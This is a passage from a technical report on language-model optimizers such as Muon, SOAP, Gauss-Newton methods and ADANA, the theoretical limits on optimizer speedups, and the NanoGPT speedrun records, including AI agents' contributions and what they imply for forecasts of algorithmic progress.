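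The saving in steps is clearer. Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's and reached a lower loss on the 72-billion-parameter model in slightly more than half as many sequential steps. It needed more than half because NVIDIA begins with small batches and doubles them repeatedly, which adds some steps at the start.

AdamW, by contrast, performed worse when NVIDIA doubled its batch to 50 million tokens on the 30-billion-parameter model, with the same gradual start. NVIDIA suggests that with so little noise left in the gradients, AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes a poor guide to step size. But NVIDIA did not retune β₁, β₂ or ε for the larger batch, and leaves that to future work, so AdamW's real batch-size limit could be higher.

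NVIDIA used its largest batches, of 100 million tokens, only to compare Muon with SOAP on another 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both optimizers trained stably, and SOAP had slightly lower loss for most of training. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, SOAP fell behind at 2 million tokens. Their model was hundreds of times smaller, and larger models generally tolerate larger batches, so 2 million tokens may have been more extreme for their model than 100 million was for NVIDIA's.

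SOAP had to be changed before it worked at this scale. To save time, the public version updates its eigenvectors only about every ten steps, and it leaves the current gradient out of that update. This caused temporary loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model and made training diverge in an 8-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA fixed the problem by updating the eigenvectors at every step, including the current gradient, and changing how SOAP estimates L and R. It now recommends this version over Muon wherever memory allows. The divergence in the larger model shows why developers hesitate to adopt an optimizer based on small experiments.

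The savings from optimizers and from lower precision appear to be compatible, at least at 8 bits. NVIDIA trained both hybrid models on 1 trillion tokens with Muon in MXFP8 and in BF16. The loss gap was small, and most benchmark scores were higher with MXFP8.

### Matrix-based optimizers in released models

Until recently, developers trained almost every large language model with AdamW. Wen and colleagues name Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon, as the notable exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three more models pretrained with Muon: GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, and DeepSeek-V4. All three developers are Chinese and release their models' weights.

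Before adopting Muon for Kimi K2, Moonshot AI measured the optimizer's speedup on much smaller models. According to Qiu and colleagues, it found a steady twofold speedup over AdamW between 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Later studies that tuned their baselines more thoroughly found a speedup of at most 1.4 times in that range, so part of the twofold figure was probably due to less thorough tuning of AdamW.

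*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the full-size Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. That stability removes one of the main risks of using Muon in an expensive run, but the result doesn't measure a speedup. Measuring one would take a second run of the same model with a well-tuned AdamW, and few developers would pay for that once the first run has succeeded.

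## Limits on how much faster any optimizer could be

Today's best optimizers need modestly fewer tokens than AdamW, but optimization theory sets no useful limit on how many a better one could save in language-model training. In one experiment, an idealized method that measures the loss's curvature far more accurately than Muon or SOAP trained a small model in less than a fifth of SOAP's steps. But it did so only with very large batches, and it saved no data at ordinary batch sizes. It is less clear whether an optimizer could save a growing share of the data as training runs get longer.

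### A noisy quadratic

Training takes many steps because the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. It takes a lot of data because each example is only a noisy guide to the best weights. A model with two weights shows why a better optimizer can cut steps more easily than data. Let the loss be

L = ½ × 100 × (w₁ − a₁)² + ½ × (w₂ − a₂)²

The best values of the two weights are a₁ and a₂, and each weight starts 1 away from its best value. Each training example gives a measurement of a₁ and one of a₂, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1.

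Without the noise, only curvature matters. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate. With a learning rate above 0.02, w₁ overshoots by more at every step and training diverges. At 0.01, w₁ reaches its target in one step, but w₂ covers only 1 percent of its remaining distance per step and takes 458 steps to get within 0.01 of its target. Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature, brings both weights to their targets in one step.

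With the noise, the best estimate of a₁ or a₂ after n examples is the average of the n noisy values, and its squared error is 1/n on average. The expected loss is then (100 + 1)/(2n), or 0.00505 after 10,000 examples. No optimizer can reliably do better unless it starts with some knowledge of where the minimum is. Newton's method reaches this loss in one step on a batch of 10,000 examples. Gradient descent can take 10,000 steps on one example each and average the weights along the way, which gives a loss of about 0.0051. Gradient descent therefore learns almost as well from the same data, but it needs 10,000 times as many steps.

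A better optimizer can still save data if gradient descent runs out of examples before it reaches the noise limit. Suppose the model has another 1,000 weights with a curvature of only 0.001, each also starting at a distance of 1 from its target, which together add 0.5 to the loss. At the same learning rate, 10,000 steps of gradient descent move these weights less than a tenth of the way to their targets, and they still contribute 0.41. Newton's method cuts their contribution to 0.00005 with the same examples. How much data a better optimizer could save in a real model therefore depends on how much of the remaining loss comes from low-curvature directions in which training has made little progress.

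### What the classical lower bounds cover

Optimization theorists have proved how many steps certain kinds of methods need in the worst case. One classical bound concerns smooth, strongly convex losses, whose curvature lies between two positive limits in every direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number κ, which is 100 in the two-weight example. To shrink the error to a fraction e of its starting value, any first-order method, meaning one that uses only gradients, needs on the order of

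√κ × ln(1/e)

steps on the hardest such problem. Gradient descent needs on the order of κ × ln(1/e). With a condition number of 10,000, gradient descent takes about 69,000 steps to cut the loss by a factor of a million, while the best first-order methods take several hundred. No first-order method can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

A different bound applies when the loss is not convex and the gradients are noisy, as in language-model training. In the worst case, finding weights where the gradient's length is below e takes on the order of 1/e⁴ noisy gradients, so halving the target length requires 16 times as many. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the noisy gradient of each batch, already achieves this rate.

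AdamW trains language models far better than SGD does, even though the noisy bound, taken literally, would leave little reason to look for anything better than SGD. One reason is that the bound describes the hardest problem in a very broad class, while language-model training is a particular problem with a lot of structure. The bound also measures progress by the length of the gradient, which can be small while the loss is still high. And it ignores constant factors, so an optimizer could need only a tenth of AdamW's tokens without violating it.

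The √κ bound also applies only to methods that use gradients alone. Newton's method uses curvature as well, so it solves a noiseless quadratic in one step whatever the condition number. Computing the exact curvature of a large model takes too much compute to be practical, but this doesn't set a minimum number of steps.

### Critical batch size

The noisy quadratic also explains why larger batches eventually stop helping. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the gradient noise. While noise dominates, each step can then make about twice as much progress. Once the noise is small, curvature sets the pace, and a more accurate gradient adds little. A common approximation for the cost of reaching a given loss is

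steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, S_min is the number of steps needed when the batch size is unlimited, and D_min is the number of tokens needed when the batch size is very small. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals D_min/S_min.

| Batch size relative to B_crit | Steps relative to S_min | Tokens relative to D_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
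| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

An optimizer that handles curvature better lowers S_min. If D_min stays the same, the critical batch size rises in proportion, and developers can use more chips at once without wasting data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found this pattern both in a noisy quadratic and in real networks. Adam and the curvature-based K-FAC, which both rescale the gradient, had much larger critical batch sizes than SGD with momentum.

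Below the critical batch size, better use of curvature may not help, and can even do harm, because of the trade-off between speed and noise that Dang and colleagues describe.

### Training with the full Gauss-Newton matrix

Muon, SOAP and Shampoo use little computation but capture only part of the curvature. To find out how much they lose by ignoring the rest, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues trained Llama-style models of 45 million and 150 million parameters with a method that uses nearly all the curvature (*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, 2025).

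Newton's method itself is risky in a neural network because the loss curves downward in some directions, and dividing by a negative curvature sends the weights uphill. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, which is never negative, and drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights:

G = Jᵀ H J

J records how each output changes with each weight, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The update subtracts G⁻¹g from the weights, where g is the gradient. For 150 million parameters, G has 2.25 × 10^16 entries and would fill 45 petabytes in BF16. Abreu and colleagues therefore never computed it, and got the same update, at least approximately, in another way:

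1. Replace the model with a linear approximation around its current weights.
2. Replace the loss with a quadratic approximation.
3. Minimize the resulting simplified loss with many small Muon steps, each on a different part of the batch.
4. Move the real weights toward that solution, stopping where the true loss is lowest.

They then counted the steps each optimizer needed to bring the 150-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.25. Each optimizer used batches so large that increasing them further would barely reduce the number of steps. The last column multiplies steps by batch size:

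| Method | Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

Full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and about 16 times fewer than Muon. The layerwise version, which leaves out how changes in one layer affect the curvature of another, came close to the full method. SOAP and Muon also treat each layer separately, so most of the gap must come from how roughly they approximate the curvature within a layer. Using the exact loss instead of its quadratic approximation made almost no difference, so information beyond curvature seems to add little.

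The advantage disappeared at smaller batches. When Abreu and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 on the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Gauss-Newton therefore avoided most of the waste that huge batches usually cause, but it didn't use data more efficiently than ordinary training does.

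The critical batch sizes fit this explanation. The number of steps AdamW needed to reach a loss of 3.4 leveled off at batches of about 4 million tokens. Muon and SOAP kept improving up to about 12 million, with shrinking gains, and Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million.

However, the experiment couldn't have found a large saving in data. The method solves its simplified problem with Muon on small batches of about 131,000 tokens, so Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon training at that batch size as the best result the method could achieve. Even if another optimizer could learn more per token than small-batch Muon, this test wouldn't detect it.

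Taking fewer steps doesn't yet save time either. With a batch of 240 million tokens, each Gauss-Newton step contains about 1,800 Muon steps that run one after another, so the 54 steps contain almost 100,000 Muon steps. The team's software is also about 1.5 times slower than standard training. To shorten a real run, developers would need a way to solve the simplified problem with many chips in parallel, or a formula that takes little compute and comes closer to the layerwise update than SOAP's does. The team also suspects that its inner loop didn't find the exact Gauss-Newton update, so 54 steps may not be the minimum.

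### Constant and growing savings

An optimizer's advantage over AdamW could also grow with the size of the run. The saving in tokens would be constant if the optimizer needed 1.4 times fewer at every scale, but it would grow without limit if the optimizer improved the exponent in the scaling law.

Suppose the loss from finite data falls as D^(−0.28) with AdamW and as D^(−0.30) with a new optimizer. To match the new optimizer's loss after D tokens, AdamW needs a number of tokens proportional to

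D^(0.30/0.28) = D^1.071

The token saving is therefore proportional to D^0.071, which rises by a factor of 1.18 for every tenfold increase in data. If the two optimizers are equal at 10 billion tokens, the savings compare as follows:

| Training tokens | Constant saving | Saving from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| 100 billion | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 | 1.39 |
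| 10 trillion | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| 100 trillion | 1.4 | 1.93 |

In small experiments, the optimizer with the better exponent would look useless, although it would be the better choice for the largest runs.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer and comparing the exponents is an unreliable way to look for such an optimizer. They trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results for each of five optimizers. The fifth, Scion, uses orthogonalized updates like Muon's.

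| Optimizer | Data exponent b | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Shampoo | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |
| Scion | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |

These numbers make little sense if taken literally. The exponents imply that AdamW improves fastest with more data, and that Muon's advantage in the data term should halve each time the data grows tenfold. But the irreducible losses imply that Muon will eventually reach a loss that AdamW can never match. The irreducible loss, E, is supposed to describe how unpredictable the text is, which doesn't depend on the optimizer.

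The fits go wrong because the constants can compensate for one another. Over a limited range of data, a larger exponent b with a larger coefficient B gives almost the same curve as a smaller b with a smaller B. When Volkova and colleagues removed a single run and refitted, the constants changed a lot but the predicted losses barely changed.

They propose fitting all five constants to AdamW only and giving every other optimizer two multipliers, one for effective parameters and one for effective data. Fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, this version predicted the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with less than half the error of the separate fits. The parameter multipliers were all close to 1, so the choice of optimizer mainly affected how much the models learned from data. Muon's data multiplier was 2.08 in one model family and 1.41 in the other. The difference may partly reflect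 tuning, because the team chose most settings on the 50-million-parameter model and reused them for larger ones.

Sharing the exponents improves predictions, but it can't show that the exponents are the same, because the law assumes they are. A real difference would also be hard to see in experiments of this size. After a tenfold increase in data, an exponent of 0.30 would leave the finite-data part of the loss 4.5 percent lower than an exponent of 0.28 would. If that part is 0.15, the difference is about 0.007, which imperfect tuning could hide.

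### Momentum with a growing memory

In theory, averaging gradients over more steps could change the exponent. AdamW and Muon already keep a running average of gradients, called momentum, but at the usual setting of 0.9 it covers roughly the last 10 steps, however long the run. In a flat direction, the gradient is tiny compared with the noise but keeps pointing the same way, so an average over thousands of steps could detect it.

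When gradients have no noise, longer memory is known to help. Nesterov's accelerated method uses a memory that grows throughout training. For quadratics whose curvatures follow a power law, Volkova and colleagues show that if the error of gradient descent falls as k^(−ω) after k steps, the error of Nesterov's method falls as k^(−(ω+1)). With noisy gradients, however, the standard version of Nesterov's method accumulates so much noise that it diverges.

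Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, found a way to keep some of the acceleration. Their method, DANA, lets the memory grow but weakens the momentum term. In a simplified form, the update at step t is

m ← (1 − 8/(8 + t)) × m + 8/(8 + t) × g

w ← w − η × (g + (1 + t)^(1−q) × m)

The average m covers roughly the last eighth of training. The exponent q controls the damping. At q = 0 there is no damping and the method diverges, as Nesterov's does, while at q = 1 it does no better than SGD.

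The analysis of DANA uses a linear model with random features, in which the variance of the data along its jth direction falls as j^(−u). In this model, momentum with a fixed memory has the same scaling exponents as plain SGD, because it only acts like a larger learning rate. DANA has better exponents whenever u is above 1, and the best damping is q = 1/u. After t steps, it has made as much progress as SGD makes in a number of steps proportional to t^(2−q).

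For u = 2.2, a model with d parameters reaches its lowest possible loss after about d^2.2 steps of SGD or d^1.42 steps of DANA. With 1,000 parameters and all constant factors set to 1, SGD takes about 4 million steps and DANA takes about 19,000. Both use the same batch size, so DANA also needs less data.

In the linear model, the gradient noise fades as the predictions improve because the targets contain no randomness. Real language data is less favorable in this respect because the next token is partly unpredictable, so much of the noise never goes away.

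Ferbach and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on web text. The results closely followed the theory. Training diverged when q was below 0.6, achieved a better loss exponent than SGD when q was from 0.6 to 0.9, and matched SGD when q was 1. But SGD is a weak baseline for language models, and the team left combining their method with Adam to later work.

### ADANA on transformers

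In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (February 2026), Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues introduced ADANA, which adds DANA's momentum to AdamW. As training proceeds, ADANA also lengthens the memory of AdamW's average of squared gradients and weakens weight decay in proportion to 1/t. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, using q = 0.85.

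ADANA's advantage over AdamW grew with model size, and at the largest sizes AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. About a quarter of the gain came from the weight-decay schedule, which made AdamW itself about 1.1 times as efficient.

Ferbach and colleagues conclude that ADANA's advantage at scale looks like a constant factor, although the growth of that advantage suggests a better exponent. They fitted scaling laws with two power-law terms, one that matters mostly in small runs and one that dominates in large ones. The exponent of the large-run term was 0.029 or 0.030 for every optimizer, so the fits don't confirm a better exponent for ADANA.

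The exponents are hard to estimate precisely. With a single power law, AdamW's exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074, depending on how high the team allowed the loss floor to be. With the same floor for all optimizers, AdamW's exponent was 0.074 and ADANA's was 0.075. The variation from the choice of floor was therefore about 25 times as large as the difference between these two optimizers.

In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (September 2026), Katie Everett and Shikai Qiu tested the idea in a way better suited to finding a change in exponent. They kept the model size fixed and trained for much longer, on up to 256 times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. They chose a separate learning rate for each optimizer, model size and training length. Everett had helped develop DANA and ADANA, and Qiu had led the earlier study of how Muon's settings should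 scale.

Across most training lengths, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many as SOAP, with no clear trend. In one of the longest runs, it needed about 1.9 times as many as SOAP. ADANA started at about 60 percent of Muon's token efficiency, at twice the Chinchilla amount of tokens, but improved steadily as training continued.

To measure the trend, Everett and Qiu calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each ADANA run. If ADANA's advantage were constant, that number would grow in proportion to ADANA's tokens, with an exponent of 1. The theory for DANA predicts an exponent of 2 − q, or 1.15.

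| Parameters | Longest training, relative to Chinchilla | Exponent, constant weight decay | Exponent, improved ADANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 256 times | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 124 million | 32 times | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 253 million | 8 times | 1.03 | 1.15 |

The improved version uses the decaying weight decay and shortens the optimizer's memory near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. With an exponent of 1.15, the token saving grows by a factor of 1.41 with every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, ADANA would match Muon at about 60 times the Chinchilla amount, or 1,200 tokens per parameter. Developers already train some small models, including Llama 3 8B, on more tokens per parameter than that.

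ADANA still gained on AdamW when Everett and Qiu tuned AdamW's memory for each training length, so a fixed memory that is too short for long runs does not fully explain ADANA's gains. The best memory for AdamW's average of squared gradients rose from 20 steps at the Chinchilla amount of training data to 1,280 steps at 128 times that amount.

This is the best evidence so far that an optimizer's data saving can grow during training, but it comes from small models. With constant weight decay, the exponent was close to 1 for the two larger models, although their runs were much shorter. Some of the points depend on extrapolating AdamW's curve beyond its longest run. The predicted value of 1.15 comes from comparing DANA with SGD on a linear model, so its close match with the comparison of ADANA and AdamW on transformers could be partly luck. Everett and Qiu can't fully separate a better exponent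 from a lower final loss, although their fits favor a better exponent for the improved ADANA.

ADANA's long averages can also make a weight's updates grow uncontrollably if the weight rarely receives a gradient, as in a mixture-of-experts model when an expert processes few tokens. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens in an idealized case and propose a more stable variant, which performed slightly worse than ADANA on ordinary transformers. They tested the variant on a synthetic mixture-of-experts problem but not on a mixture-of-experts language model.

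Batch size could be a bigger obstacle. Everett and Qiu trained the 51-million-parameter model on a fixed number of tokens with different batch sizes. ADANA's loss began to rise at a batch size of only 131,000 tokens, while AdamW's stayed close to its best up to about 524,000. This may be partly because, in theory, the benefit of a growing memory increases with the number of steps, and larger batches mean fewer steps. Preliminary runs by Ferbach and colleagues were more encouraging. With batches of 524,000 tokens and less damping, ADANA did badly in the smallest models but overtook Muon in the largest.

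NVIDIA's large Muon runs used batches of 25 million tokens or more. If ADANA's advantage depends on taking many steps, developers would have to choose between using a growing memory to save data and using very large batches, where Gauss-Newton did best, to save time.

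## Whether improvements in public training contests are slowing

Theory leaves a lot of room for better optimizers but doesn't predict how quickly people will find them. Public contests with fixed targets give some evidence of the pace. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which has the longest series of records, contributors cut training time by 29 percent a month during the first eight months and by about 5 percent a month over the following year or so. Much of the slowdown came when they ran out of known techniques to copy. Since early 2025, the gain per record has been roughly steady.

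### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf measures how long a training algorithm takes on fixed hardware to reach a target quality in tasks such as speech recognition and translation. Entrants can change the optimizer, its schedule, the batch size and the selection of training data, but not the model. An entry that does not reach a task's target within the time limit gets no credit for that task.

The contest has two rulesets. Under external tuning, entrants submit a range of settings, the organizers try several on each task, and the best run counts. Under self-tuning, one configuration has to work on every task. The first round drew 18 entries from 10 teams, according to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025). A distributed version of Shampoo won under external tuning, training 28 percent faster than the NAdamW baseline, according to MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs AlgoPerf. That is in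 line with the speedups of 1.1 to 1.4 times in well-tuned language-model comparisons, although those count tokens and AlgoPerf measures time.

Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the usual decay of the learning rate with an average of past weights, won the first self-tuning contest. An updated version won again when *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, but it reached the target on only six. The second-place entry's settings made it effectively a well-tuned AdamW. The best Muon entry came sixth, but it often narrowly missed the targets and would have come first if they had been 12 percent easier.

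These results show how hard it is to find settings that work everywhere, but two rounds are weak evidence about the pace of progress. Between rounds, the organizers changed the hardware and time limits and added a language-modeling task. The 2026 results cover only self-tuning, so they don't show whether anyone has improved on Shampoo's winning margin when tuning is allowed.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

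The speedrun has a longer record. Contributors race to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must leave the stream of training text unchanged and run the program often enough to show that its average loss meets the target. They can change almost everything else, including the architecture.

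Jordan's repository lists the dates of the early records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the series up to March 2026 and later extended its analysis to April. In June, the company Recursive announced a faster time in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026).

| Date | Record number | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | 1 | 45 |
| October 4, 2024 | 3 | 24.9 |
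| November 19, 2024 | 12 | 5.03 |
| January 26, 2025 | 21 | 2.93 |
| February 1, 2025 | 21, under new timing rules | 3.00 |
| Early 2026 | 69 | 1.59 |
| March 2026 | 77 | 1.43 |
| April 2026 | 82 | about 1.36 |
| June 11, 2026 | – | 1.29 |

The average reductions in training time follow from these figures:

| Period | Reduction per record | Reduction per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 12.8% | 29% |
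| February 2025 to April 2026 | 1.3% | 5% |
| April to June 2026 | – | about 3% |

The last period is too short to show a trend, and progress within the middle one was uneven. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell quickly, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. Between July 2025 and April 2026 it fell by roughly 8 percent a month, so extrapolating from the spring of 2025 would have greatly underestimated later progress.

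The gain per record has changed much less since early 2025. It averaged 1.3 percent between records 21 and 69 and 1.2 percent between records 69 and 82.

### Labor per improvement

A monthly rate of improvement also depends on how much people work. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated the labor behind each record by interviewing two leading contributors and having a language model judge the code changes. Before record 19, set in January 2025, a 1 percent improvement cost about $200 in labor. Afterwards it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours at $150 an hour.

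According to METR's figures, contributors put in about 45 hours a month before record 19 and nearly 90 hours a month after it, so falling effort doesn't explain the drop in early 2025.

A better explanation is that the contest began far behind existing research. METR found that most of the first 20 records imported or adapted known techniques, such as rotary embeddings, a way to represent word order. A third of the later records were new inventions. METR estimates that an invention takes about eight times as much labor per 1 percent gain as an imported idea, not counting the work of the researchers who originally developed the imported idea. The early rate of improvement mostly reflected how fast contributors could catch up with existing research, so it is a poor guide to the supply of new ideas.

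After record 19, the labor needed for a 1 percent gain did not clearly rise as training became twice as fast. In *GATE*'s growth equation, that would mean almost no "fishing out" over this range. But METR calls the stability surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The labor estimates are also rough. For six records where contributors gave their own figures, the language model underestimated the total by 37 percent. The estimated total of 1,650 hours for the whole contest also leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported.

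### How much came from optimizers and number formats

Jordan's descriptions of the first 21 records make it possible to separate the sources of the gain, though some records combine several changes. Multiplying the speedups in each group gives these totals:

| What changed | Records | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer, batch size or number format | 3, 4, 6, 10, 21 | 1.75 |
| Architecture, attention or general code | 5, 7, 8, 12–18 | 3.77 |
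| Changes from both groups | 2, 9, 11, 19, 20 | 2.32 |

Muon's introduction and first refinements, in records 3 and 4, made training 1.41 times as fast. Spreading Muon's extra work across the chips sped up training by another factor of 1.16. Lower precision produced much smaller gains. Storing activations in BF16 made training 1.05 times as fast, and an FP8 output layer was one of three changes in a record that sped up training by a factor of 1.08.

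Architecture and engineering also accounted for most of the faster progress in 2025. The post on the 20 percent drop estimates how many seconds each of 16 changes saved. Varying the batch size, better coefficients for Muon's orthogonalization, a faster optimizer step and wider use of BF16 account for about 6 of the 28 seconds saved. The rest came mainly from changes to attention and other parts of the model, and from faster code.

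Most of the speedup came from doing less computation. By early 2025, the number of training tokens had fallen by a factor of 13.7, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, and training time had fallen by a factor of 15. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the operations used in record-setting runs up to 2026 and likewise finds that everything besides the reduction in operations made training only about 1.1 times faster.

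The speedrun says little about whether low precision is running out, because H100 chips have no fast 4-bit mode.

A separate track of the contest isolates optimizers better by fixing the model and data and counting training steps instead of time. Contributors can change only the optimizer, its schedule, the starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the best human entry in May 2026 needed 2,990 steps. By August, a human entry awaiting review claimed 2,600, which is 13 percent fewer than the May entry and 20 percent fewer than a tuned Muon baseline of 3,250. Optimizers were still improving on this task, but the track was new, and the main contest also had its largest gains early.

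### Why the records may not reflect training at scale

A record run lasts about 1,450 steps, too few for some optimizers to show an advantage. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, May 2026) describes a student team's failed attempts to improve the recipe with several newer optimizers, including AdEMAMix and a schedule-free version of Adam. The team thinks these methods failed because they build up slow averages, which need more than 1,500 steps to become useful. ADANA would face the same problem. Progress in the speedrun could therefore stall even while optimizers for large models improve.

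The recipe has also become closely fitted to its target. According to djdumpling, the last 200 steps largely decide whether a run reaches 3.28, and contributors have tuned those steps by hand for months. A new component has to beat a carefully tuned old one, usually before anyone has retuned the rest of the recipe around it. The team tried a couple of dozen ideas and found one that worked, a small change to attention that saved 0.6 seconds.

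Some improvements may be useless outside the contest. Jordan concedes that some techniques probably won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the model's output scores. Fixed overhead, such as loading data, also takes up a larger share of a short run but matters little when training takes weeks. The public list contains only successes, so new records could keep appearing steadily even if the number of failed attempts were rising.

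### What AI systems have contributed

In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that AI agents struggled to reproduce past records. Even with detailed explanations of the code changes behind each record, agents built on models such as R1 and o3-mini could not match the human speedups.

By early 2026, four official records credited an AI system alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 percent for three of the systems, about the same as a typical human record. Aster's improvement, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, came from reorganizing memory access in GPU code. METR judged that none of the four records involved a deep idea, but noted that they looked much like other recent records. Nobody has published how much human guidance or how many failed attempts the four records involved.

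METR then ran six agents for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from record 78. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models produced no speedup that held up in repeated tests. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the two best agents' speedup, and described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Recursive's automated system did better in June, cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, or 2.8 percent.

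AI agents have made larger gains on the optimizer track, mostly by combining existing methods. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cut the number of training steps to 2,930, 60 fewer than the human record. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of H200 chip time. They could read the public entries and built heavily on them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

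In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, agents had no internet access and started from a baseline that took 3,290 steps under stricter checks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the best human claim. Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method. The models may also have remembered published work. In earlier runs that METR started from an old record, one agent proposed applying improvements that people had made later.

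Before these contests, researchers had already found a new optimizer, Lion, through an automated search of possible update rules, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes. Lion's rule is simple enough for people to read and analyze, but Wen and colleagues found that optimizers of its type gave smaller gains than matrix-based ones.

### Whether the gains carried over to larger models

The best evidence that speedrun gains transfer to larger models comes from improvements that people found. Muon entered the speedrun in record 3 and was later used to train Kimi K2, a model with about 8,000 times as many parameters. Jordan also scaled the October 18, 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it matched the benchmark score of the largest GPT-2 for $233. The earlier replication cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline,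 so a large part of the gain survived at the larger size, although the two comparisons use different measures of quality.

Later improvements from the speedrun transferred too, including many of the latest ones in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small training project. In January, Willison (2026) quoted an account of a nanochat model that passed GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training, at a cost of about $73.

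No comparable test appears to exist for the AI-found speedrun records or optimizer recipes. Recursive's system also improved a nanochat training recipe, reaching an earlier result about 1.3 times faster than the best public entry, but that contest allows only five minutes of training on one chip. Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun will scale.

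## What the remaining room implies for forecasts of algorithmic progress

The remaining gains from optimizers are small compared with the progress many forecasts assume, in which algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every few months. A 1.4-fold saving in tokens, near the top of what carefully tuned comparisons find, equals about four months of progress at the rate researchers estimated in 2024. Savings from lower precision hardly count toward that rate. Whether the trend continues depends more on better data, new architectures and larger compute budgets.

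### How researchers estimate the trend

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same performance. Developers rarely retrain old models with new methods, so researchers usually infer the trend from the training compute, performance and release dates of published models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to measure algorithmic progress. The simpler one picks a level of performance, finds models that reached it at different times, and measures how fast the required compute fell. With few models at each level, one odd pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the required compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The other approach fits a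 formula relating performance, compute and time to many models at once. It uses more of the data, but the result depends on the assumptions built into the formula.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), for years the standard reference, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used a statistical model and data on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That interval corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, close to the 2 to 6 times given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

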